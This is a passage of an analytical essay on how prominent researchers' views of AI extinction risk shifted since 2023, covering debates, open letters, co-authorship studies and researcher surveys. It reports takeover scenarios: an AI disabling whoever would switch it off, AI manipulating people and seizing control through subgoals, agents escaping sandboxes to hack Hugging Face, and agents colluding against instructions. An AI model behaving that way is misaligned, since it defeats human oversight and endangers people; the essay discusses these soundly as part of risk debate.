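Both men describe their motives from memory, and people often do not notice when others have influenced them. The order of events somewhat supports their accounts. Bengio had heard Russell's arguments for years without accepting them, so hearing colleagues' worries was not enough to persuade him. He also signed the pause letter more than a month before Hinton spoke out, so he was not following Hinton's public example.

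In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent. He said he would be much happier if he weren't worried and had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to be, but nobody had managed it. The quotation appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In May 2023 Bengio also told the Financial Times that if experts disagree, nobody knows whether AI is dangerous, so people must protect themselves.

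### LeCun's objections and the replies

LeCun told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that it would take many years. He called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

Part of LeCun's case in 2023 was that large language models would not grow into human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world or ability to plan in it. In his view, nobody yet had a design for the dangerous machine, so it made no sense to discuss how to make it safe. He compared this to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before turbojets existed. Engineers later made them extremely reliable.

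Engineers made jets reliable partly by studying the ones that crashed. Hinton argues that this would not work for an AI that took over, because nobody would be left to learn from the accident. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that people would get no second chance, as reported in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He told Ford that the desire to take over the world correlated with testosterone rather than intelligence, and in Paris he called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". People and other social animals evolved to compete for rank, and nobody needs to build that drive into a computer.

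Hinton's reply describes how AI could seek control without any such drive. At a conference in May 2023, he said his big worry was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, meaning intermediate aims that serve a larger one. He said such a system would quickly realize that gaining control helps it achieve almost any other goal.

Russell had made the point to LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves that person alone and 1 if it disables them first. A robot built only to maximize its expected score will therefore disable the person, even without any drive for power. LeCun answered that engineers would include safeguards in the objective. In this example,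 a penalty of more than 0.01 points for harming anyone would remove the incentive. The disagreement is about whether designers can think of all the necessary penalties in advance when the system is better than they are at finding loopholes.

In the Paris talk, LeCun also pointed to a simpler safeguard, saying that any AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He added that people who realized it was unsafe could just not build it. Hinton had addressed the off switch a month earlier, arguing that systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. He said a system that couldn't pull a lever could persuade someone else to pull it, just as a person can cause the invasion of a building in Washington without ever going there.

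LeCun also argued from authority in 2023, when he called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. jai replied that the people worried now included both of LeCun's fellow prizewinners and the heads of the three leading laboratories. By May 2023, his claim was wrong about those at the top of the field. Surveys would have to show whether it held for the thousands of less famous people who build models.

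LeCun and Bengio debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debate, where the audience votes before and after and the side that gains votes wins. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential risk, as the host put it to LeCun in an interview published by The Hub. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and LeCun opposed it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. By the figures usually given, support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

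A net change of three points could mean that 3 people in 100 abandoned the motion, or that 20 abandoned it and 17 others took it up. Two-thirds of the audience believed in the risk when they arrived, and the overall split barely changed after they heard both sides. The result doesn't resemble a cascade, and it is a weak test of group polarization because the audience was mixed.

### Ng's estimate

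Ng called the pause "a terrible idea" as soon as the letter became news. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that governments harm competition and set a bad precedent when they halt technologies they don't understand (Fortune, 30 March 2023). He also thought six months would achieve little, because human-level AI was decades away.

Andrew Ng was more tentative about extinction itself. After the extinction statement came out, he wrote on Twitter that he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He promised to look into it and asked his followers for arguments on either side, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. At about the same time, Bengio was asking people to talk him out of his worry.

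Ng then talked to Hinton. In June 2023 they both said that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change, Analytics India Magazine reported. Ng added that they both thought AI models understand the world, which put him closer to Hinton than to LeCun on that question. He suggested that working through such technical questions would move researchers toward agreement on the dangers.

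In December, six months later, Ng submitted a statement to the same Senate forum as Bengio. He wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he had now spoken with many of the leading people worried about AI and still saw no plausible path to extinction. He said most arguments for one came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He compared this to fearing that radio waves from Earth might attract aliens who would wipe everyone out.

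He nevertheless proposed a way to put a number on the risk: list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each and multiply. His example covered a takeover within 100 years:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
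- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million. Ng calculated that at that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years on average. He said the calculation was meant to illustrate the method and that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

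Hinton's usual figure of 10 per cent is a million times higher, but giving each of Ng's three steps a probability of about 46 per cent would produce it. The steps also depend on one another. A system clever enough to go unnoticed by every other AI is more likely to get hold of weapons, so the third step's probability should be estimated as if the first two had happened. The total covers only one scenario and leaves out Bengio's example of someone deliberately building a murderous AI.

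Ng suspected that people who named higher figures were making a known mistake. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that someone asked about the chance of a tsunami in California will picture tsunamis and overestimate it, which is an example of the availability heuristic. Ng also described media that amplify sensational claims and people who profit from spreading them. Together, these make up most of what is called an availability cascade, though he didn't use the term.

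But the heuristic can also lead people to underestimate a disaster that has no examples. Pictures of real tsunamis come easily to mind, whereas nobody has seen a human extinction. Ng's related point, that people exaggerate very small probabilities, explains high estimates only if the true probability is very small, which is disputed.

### Do companies profit from the fear?

Ng accused large AI companies of attempting regulatory capture, which means turning the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He told The Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some big technology firms did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He argued that this fear would lead to licensing. A ten-million-dollar licence would be a minor expense for Google but would put a small startup out of business.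 In his December statement, Ng wrote that such rules would "pull up the ladder" behind the established firms.

Besides blaming companies, he wrote that some people who spread the fear were sincere, but that non-profits could raise money to fight imaginary dangers and individuals could gain fame and speaking fees.

Hinton replied on Twitter to Ng's October interview. He wrote that Ng was calling extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, and that his own departure from Google to speak freely about the risk was "a data point that does not fit". Musk objected that the danger came from giant computer clusters costing billions, not from "some startup in a garage". Both replies appear in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

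Hinton's resignation is good evidence that Ng's charge doesn't apply to him, since he was no longer in a position to win a licence for anybody. It isn't evidence about the heads of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whom the charge fits better. But Bengio said in 2024 that over the previous year the lobbies of big technology companies, including the makers of the most advanced models, had been pushing people to reject "any kind of governance intervention", according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. That seems at odds with wanting regulation, though a company might ask for rules in public and resist them in private, or want only the ones that hurt its rivals.

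The sceptics also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and would have suffered from limits on open-source AI. Ng ran his own AI businesses.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accelerationist case, that society should develop AI as fast as it can. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI would improve almost everything people do with their intelligence, from teaching children to finding cures. He considered it a category error to think AI would decide to kill humanity, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no more wish to kill than a toaster does. He sorted those who warned about AI into "Baptists", who believe what they say, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from restrictions. The names come from American Prohibition, when preachers and smugglers both wanted to keep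 alcohol illegal. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

The reply to LeCun also applies to the category-error argument, since the coffee robot is also only code. The argument about lives depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster. If Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million is right, removing the risk of extinction altogether would save, on average, 800 of the about 8 billion people alive today, and a delay that held up even one useful medicine could easily lead to more deaths than that. If Hinton's 10 per cent is right, removing the risk would save 800 million.

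In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen called Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he had come across in 20 years. He described politicians, activists, professors and journalists as competing to set off availability cascades, and gave communism, Nazism and democracy as examples. The essay does not mention AI. A reader could apply the theory to fears of extinction, but that would not show the fears are mistaken, because Andreessen insists that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade. He also says that startup founders try to start cascades about their own products, so the theory would apply just as well to excitement about AI.

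### Where they stood in late 2026

Two events brought the argument back to the front pages in 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that reached 150 million views, he accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

LeCun had by then left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the July incident on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI, "super toxic", and called Dario Amodei of Anthropic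 "completely deluded".

The incident does count against one position that LeCun and Ng took in 2023, that governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone. Ng drew a comparison with electric motors, which governments do not regulate, although they do regulate the medical devices that contain them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, so rules that covered only finished products would have missed them.

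Ng told Bloomberg TV in September that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had before. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that his wording had barely changed in three years. She disputed his accusation against the industry because her outlet's reporting on the new wave of warnings had found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination.

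LeCun called the executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". His view of what the warnings do for the industry is hard to reconcile with Ng's. They agree that the danger is unreal but explain the warnings differently, which suggests they were thinking separately more than repeating a shared argument.

Hinton still put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had complained in September that the figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he meant the number to convey how serious the risk was, not to predict anything. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. He still argued that a system might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people" even if nobody intended harm (Ma,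 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In November, Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl", though he was pleased that Anthropic was speaking openly about the dangers of its technology (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

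Bengio was less forgiving of the companies. "We're losing control," he told AFP (2026) in September. In his open letter of 8 October, he urged researchers who truly prioritize safety to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was failing to slow a dangerous race and sometimes came second to shipping the next model. He wrote that AI agents were already "colluding with each other against explicit instructions". If so, other AI systems seem less reliable at reporting a rogue one than Ng assumed in the second step of his calculation.

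The letter is also hopeful in places. Bengio wrote that he had never been more confident that a path existed to AI that stays under human control. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, described the plan to build systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and to use them to monitor systems that do pursue goals. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

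### Who moved

Bengio changed his view the most. Group polarization does not explain this, because it strengthens the view people already lean toward, and he had leaned toward dismissing the risk. Doubters would be expected to join a cascade, but Bengio and Hinton both say they were responding to what machines could do. They seem to have changed their minds mostly because those abilities surprised them, though colleagues had some influence on Hinton's decision to speak out.

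LeCun and Ng did not join. They argued against the pause in April 2023 before an audience of thousands, VentureBeat reported, and both were still giving interviews on the subject in the autumn of 2026. Their dissent rules out a cascade that swept up everybody, but less prominent researchers could still have been caught in one. Famous scientists think they have unusually good information, so they should be the least likely to follow a herd.

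It is harder to say whether the two sceptics, LeCun and Ng, became more sceptical, because Ng in 2015 and LeCun in 2018 had already treated the danger as not worth worrying about. Their beliefs changed little, but they became more hostile to their opponents. LeCun debated safeguards with Russell and Bengio in 2019, and in 2026 he called Amodei "crazy". Ng was asking for arguments in June 2023 and questioning motives by October.

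Hinton is the best case for measuring movement among worried researchers, because he has given so many numbers. His estimate rose modestly, and most of the rise came early. In 2023 he spoke of about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. In February 2024 he suggested telling governments that there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. He raised his public figure later that year, and in October 2026 he gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent, which he had given before.

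In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, higher than the figure he usually gave in public. He explained that he gave the lower figure because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller, and he wanted to take their opinions into account. His colleagues' influence therefore made his public position more moderate, which is the reverse of group polarization. It also made his public figure less than independent evidence, since averaging it with his colleagues' estimates would count their views twice.

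Hinton and Bengio both came to demand more. In May 2023 Hinton did not want to stop development, but by October 2026 he wanted an international body to contain it. Bengio went from supporting a six-month pause to asking people to give up their jobs. Group polarization predicts this kind of shift toward more extreme positions, but the shift came after three years of rapid progress in AI and an attack by escaped agents. Anyone who was already worried had reason to ask for more, whether or not they talked mainly to people who agreed with them.

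LeCun may have reasoned soundly about the same attack. If he expected poorly built sandboxes to leak whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, a leak gave him no evidence about the larger danger. It was strong evidence to Hinton, who said that people had regarded such events as pure fantasy a few years earlier. Biased assimilation could produce the same divergence, and public statements alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

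### Whom journalists quote

All of this comes from a handful of men who became prominent in the dispute because they disagree so sharply. AI Impacts expected "strong selection bias" in its collection, both in who gets quoted and in which of their words. Ng complained to the Senate that the media amplify sensational statements and ignore balanced ones. Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, made a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), writing that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and that the media too rarely distinguish the two.

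Taylor's Fortune article of June 2023 shows how the selection can work. It reported a poll of 119 chief executives. Of these, 42 per cent said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and the other 58 per cent said they were not worried. The headline contrasted "almost half of CEOs" with "one 'A.I. godfather'", LeCun, which made him seem nearly alone.

Reporters' choice of whom to quote can make researchers look divided into two camps when they aren't. If 100 researchers held estimates of the risk spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, and a reporter always called the one at each end, readers would see two experts 50 points apart. This selection also distorts the picture of who changes their mind, because reporters cover a scientist who renounces his life's work, or one who calls the whole idea ridiculous year after year, but not one whose estimate drifts from 15 per cent to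 8.

Some researchers held intermediate views. Demis Hassabis told Ford in 2018 that he was "in the middle" on existential risk, and in 2023 he signed the extinction statement. Marcus told Ford that the chance of AI escaping control any time soon was "pretty low", and in 2026 he still thought AI would not kill everyone by 2030.

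## Open letters, counter-letters and research networks

Tens of thousands of people who never spoke to a reporter about AI risk signed open letters or statements about it in 2023. Their signatures are public and dated, but they are limited evidence of herding or polarization among people less famous than Hinton and LeCun, because people can sign the same letter for different reasons.

### Why people signed

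In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter for their reasons. They sent 143 emails to the first 100 signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

In a cascade, the first few choices carry most of the information, so it matters what the first signatures meant. The Future of Life Institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the letter, when there were no public signatures to follow.

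Almost no respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that "a few" shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's existence, but gave no count. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

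The interviewees all believed that AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, because competition put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted regulators to act and said that they would make a difference, unlike a thousand signatures. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Most interviewees worried about jobs, and various people mentioned propaganda, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, the treatment of workers who label data and the power of a few companies.

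A drastic demand did not reliably show that someone feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was mainly worried about extinction and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. But Vardi, who said that "doomsday is not upon us", was one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

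The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is biased. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signers had a reason to distance themselves from the passages that critics had mocked. The interviews show that some eminent signers rejected much of what they had signed, but not what share of all signers feared extinction.

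Baeza-Yates said he knew the letter could make an impact because of its main signatories. Their names influenced him as publicity rather than as evidence that the letter was right, so his decision fits neither an information cascade nor a reputational one. His signature could still start a cascade among readers, who might take it as a sign of agreement, like the fourth speaker in Kuran and Sunstein's imaginary conversation about Love Canal.

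The error could be large. Suppose an organizer approaches 100 researchers, of whom 20 fear extinction and 80 only want AI companies to slow down. If 18 of the fearful and 40 of the others sign, the letter has 58 signers. A reader who assumes every signer fears extinction will think the fear is almost three times as common as it is.

Even the extinction statement, which names extinction explicitly, was open to different readings. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it but later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had understood the statement to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quotes the environmentalist Bill McKibben as saying he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years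 earlier and hoped people might tackle one such challenge in time.

### The counter-letters

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied to the pause letter within days. Published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, it attributed the harms of AI to the acts of the people and companies that deploy it, and called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefit supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which counted Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor.

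According to Fox Business, the four had proposed one of the letter's measures, watermarks for synthetic media, in 2021. Like Vardi, they cared most about present dangers and disliked the letter's framing. But he signed it and they denounced it, so sorting people by signature would put them in opposite camps.

BCS, Britain's professional body for information technology, invited signatures for a letter on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. The text, in BCS's *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good*, begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and says AI will do good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The signers asked for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to build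 and manage AI. BCS had already opposed a pause, arguing that not everyone would obey and bad actors would gain an advantage.

By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed, according to BCS's *The future of AI*. They included the AI ethicists Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, of Oxford, and Alan Bundy, who works on automated reasoning at Edinburgh. Many of the others on the published list were fellows or officers of BCS, which has about 70,000 members. The letter is the clearest case of a group answering the extinction warnings with a flat denial, but it gives no argument for its opening claim, and a professional body has an obvious interest in professional standards.

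Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at the end of October, as governments prepared to meet at Bletchley Park. Its signers wanted governments to support independent research, public scrutiny and new competitors, through approaches ranging from open-source software to open science. They conceded that people could abuse openly available models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public access makes technology safer. They took no position on the probability of extinction.

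The letter has 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Ng and Anjney Midha of Andreessen's venture capital firm signed it. So did Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who are known for research on the harms of existing AI systems, and Arvind Narayanan, who had helped write the May reply to the extinction statement. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) presented the letter as an alternative to choosing between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and warned that some people were using that fear to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI.

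At least two people, Schneier and Audrey Tang (then Taiwan's digital minister), signed both this statement and the extinction statement. The two positions are compatible, since someone can give the risk high priority and believe that openness reduces it. But few of the most prominent signers seem to have held both. Of the top 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list, only Tang's is among the 82 that Mozilla displays. This suggests some sorting by opinion, although the organizers may have invited different people, and executives of companies with proprietary models had little reason to sign Mozilla's text.

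### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Much of the opposition to the warnings concerned priorities. *Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023 that talk of doomsday encourages an international race to build AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate it. Gebru called it a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combined these and similar complaints into one argument, in which extinction warnings have four effects:

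- They increase hype about AI and investment in it.
- They let technology executives dominate debates on policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- They help companies keep the discussion on future risks.
- They lead politicians to write laws for future systems.

The argument concludes that the warnings draw attention and resources away from harms such as misinformation, violations of privacy and biased decisions.

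Swoboda and colleagues doubted almost every step of the argument. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually did so by playing risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

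They also disputed the assumption that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks took the same view when he released the extinction statement, saying that governments should confront future threats while they deal with immediate ones. McKibben evidently thought that people could be concerned about AI without being less concerned about the climate.

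One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, is not a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. The paper does acknowledge possible trade-offs. For example, money spent on removing biased text from a model's training data might do little to prevent extinction.

There is good evidence that attention to present harms survived, but it doesn't settle the argument. Suppose newspapers went from 100 articles a month on present harms and 10 on extinction to 150 and 200. Coverage of present harms would have grown by half, but its share of the total would have fallen from 91 to 43 per cent. Swoboda and colleagues could cite the growth, and their opponents the falling share. The share matters more for things in short supply, such as a minister's time. Nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings, although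 experimenters have since tested the warnings' effect on individual members of the public.

Even a sound distraction argument would not show that extinction is unlikely. But it could persuade someone who thought the risk was real but remote to stop talking about it. If many people accepted the argument, it would therefore change what they say in public more than how likely they think extinction is.

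### Testing the two-camp picture

People who make the distraction argument tend to belong to the AI ethics camp, and the people they criticize to the AI safety camp. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the two camps as stereotypes that contain some truth. They trace the dispute partly to disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous systems that they cannot control. People who think this is likely see work on bias alone as futile in the face of a much larger danger. People who think the chance is negligible see no good reason for the other side's priorities, so they look for bad ones, such as self-interest or a corrupt ideology.

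The two fields also differ in their values. Safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. The fields grew out of different disciplines and have interacted little. These differences existed before the pause letter and can be explained without a cascade.

Bristow and colleagues object to the two-camp picture mainly because opinions vary on too many questions. They list nine, such as whether recent AI is a real leap in capability, whether people can steer the technology's development, and whether open models will be dangerous. If each had a yes-or-no answer, 512 combinations of views would be possible, and people perfectly sorted into two camps would hold only two of them. They also name groups that fit neither stereotype, including accelerationists,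 security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries. In 2024 the division did not match the left-right divide.

Mozilla's list of signers fits this account. It included people who thought AI companies were doing serious harm and people who thought regulators were the greater danger, but they agreed about openness. Bristow and colleagues give other examples of letters with signers from both sides of the divide, including calls to restrict non-consensual deepfakes and to protect independent researchers who test AI systems.

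People like Schneier have been called "surprising validators" because they publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. They can break pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group keep quiet because each wrongly believes nobody else shares their doubts. If many researchers were silent for this reason, the camps would have looked more united than they were.

Bristow and colleagues wrote to calm a quarrel, so they had a motive to stress what the sides share. They also measured nothing, and it is easier to find examples of people who cross a divide than to establish how many do.

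### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

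Each paper's score was its safety matches divided by all its matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Of the papers, 45 per cent were pure safety, 46 per cent pure ethics and 9 per cent mixed. Authors received labels in the same way, based on all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller found that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author ties joined people on the same side of the split between safety and ethics. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. They concluded that the split is part of the field's structure and not only a verbal dispute.

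The method exaggerates the split, because a paper's keywords count toward the label of everyone who wrote it. If five people write two safety papers together and nothing else, all five are labelled safety authors, and every tie among them counts as a tie within the camp. Homophily would be high even if nobody avoided working with the other camp. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling also removes the link between sharing a paper and sharing a label, so the check can't measure how much of the 83.1 per cent is due to that link.

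Of these authors, 51 per cent were mixed, 27 per cent pure safety and 22 per cent pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe same-side ties as ties between people who work exclusively in one field, but their own definitions rule that out. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would count for both. If the calculation had covered only pure authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent by definition. It must therefore have included mixed authors, presumably on whichever side they leaned toward. The field is less divided than the homophily figure suggests, because half of its regular authors have used both vocabularies.

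According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers also carry more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. The detailed results are about authors instead, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. The connection between the fields looks less fragile when this figure is compared with the one for a shuffled version of the same network.

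| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paths between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Paths that run through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Paths that run through the top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five co-authorship steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few prolific authors connect almost everybody in any such network, so most of the concentration would exist wherever one drew the line between two groups. The last row is better evidence of a gap. Even so, safety and ethics researchers were slightly closer to one another than ethics researchers were among themselves. Only 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs were within five steps, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety pairs.

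The study also provides little evidence about researchers' views on extinction. Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "interpretability", so someone who stops chatbots from giving out dangerous recipes counts as a safety author even if they find the idea of extinction absurd. And researchers usually co-author with people who share their department or methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the separation is unusual without figures for two neighbouring fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

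Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so they could not show whether the fields moved apart in 2023. Repeating the calculation separately for the years before and after the pause letter would test this. If homophily was as high in 2021 as in 2024, the public dispute exposed a division that already existed. For now, the study supports only the weaker conclusion that safety and ethics researchers work together less than they might. This is a condition for opposite cascades or group polarization, but it does not show that either happened.

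### New coalitions

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in a letter proposing three American policies to address both present harms and future threats. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That statement has 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. Moving from a six-month pause to an open-ended ban is the kind of shift that group polarization predicts, but AI had also become far more capable in the meantime.

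In March 2026 the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters oppose replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had raised both worries three years earlier. The institute calls the supporters a broad coalition, but as the organizer it has an interest in saying so.

Narayanan and other critics of the 2023 warnings later worked with Bengio and Hinton on the International AI Safety Report. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had answered the pause letter with an essay titled "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks", which Struckman and Kupiec cite. Roytburg and Miller list Kapoor among the contributors to the report's January 2025 edition, along with Deborah Raji, who had signed Mozilla's statement.

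Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness, so the critics' participation did not give their concerns equal space. But the two sides still worked on the report together, which is evidence against the simplest account of polarization, in which they moved steadily apart.

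## Surveys of AI researchers before and after the warnings

Anonymous surveys reach researchers who never signed a letter or spoke to a reporter. AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the last two surveys, so comparing those two surveys shows whether researchers became more alarmed.

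### Who took part

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results of their 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17 per cent. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could find from six venues, including the original two. Their emails reached 18,459 addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent. The 2023 survey closed on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

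The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. For the main question on risk, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided a probability of 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

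### What changed and what did not

The table gives the main results that Grace and colleagues reported. A dash marks a figure they did not give for 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
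| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

If an information cascade had moved the field toward alarm in 2023, researchers' estimates of the risk should have risen, because a cascade changes private beliefs as well as public choices. Two of the field's most famous scientists had spent months telling their colleagues to worry. But by October the typical researcher's estimate was the same as in 2016, and the mean had fallen by about a third in little more than a year.

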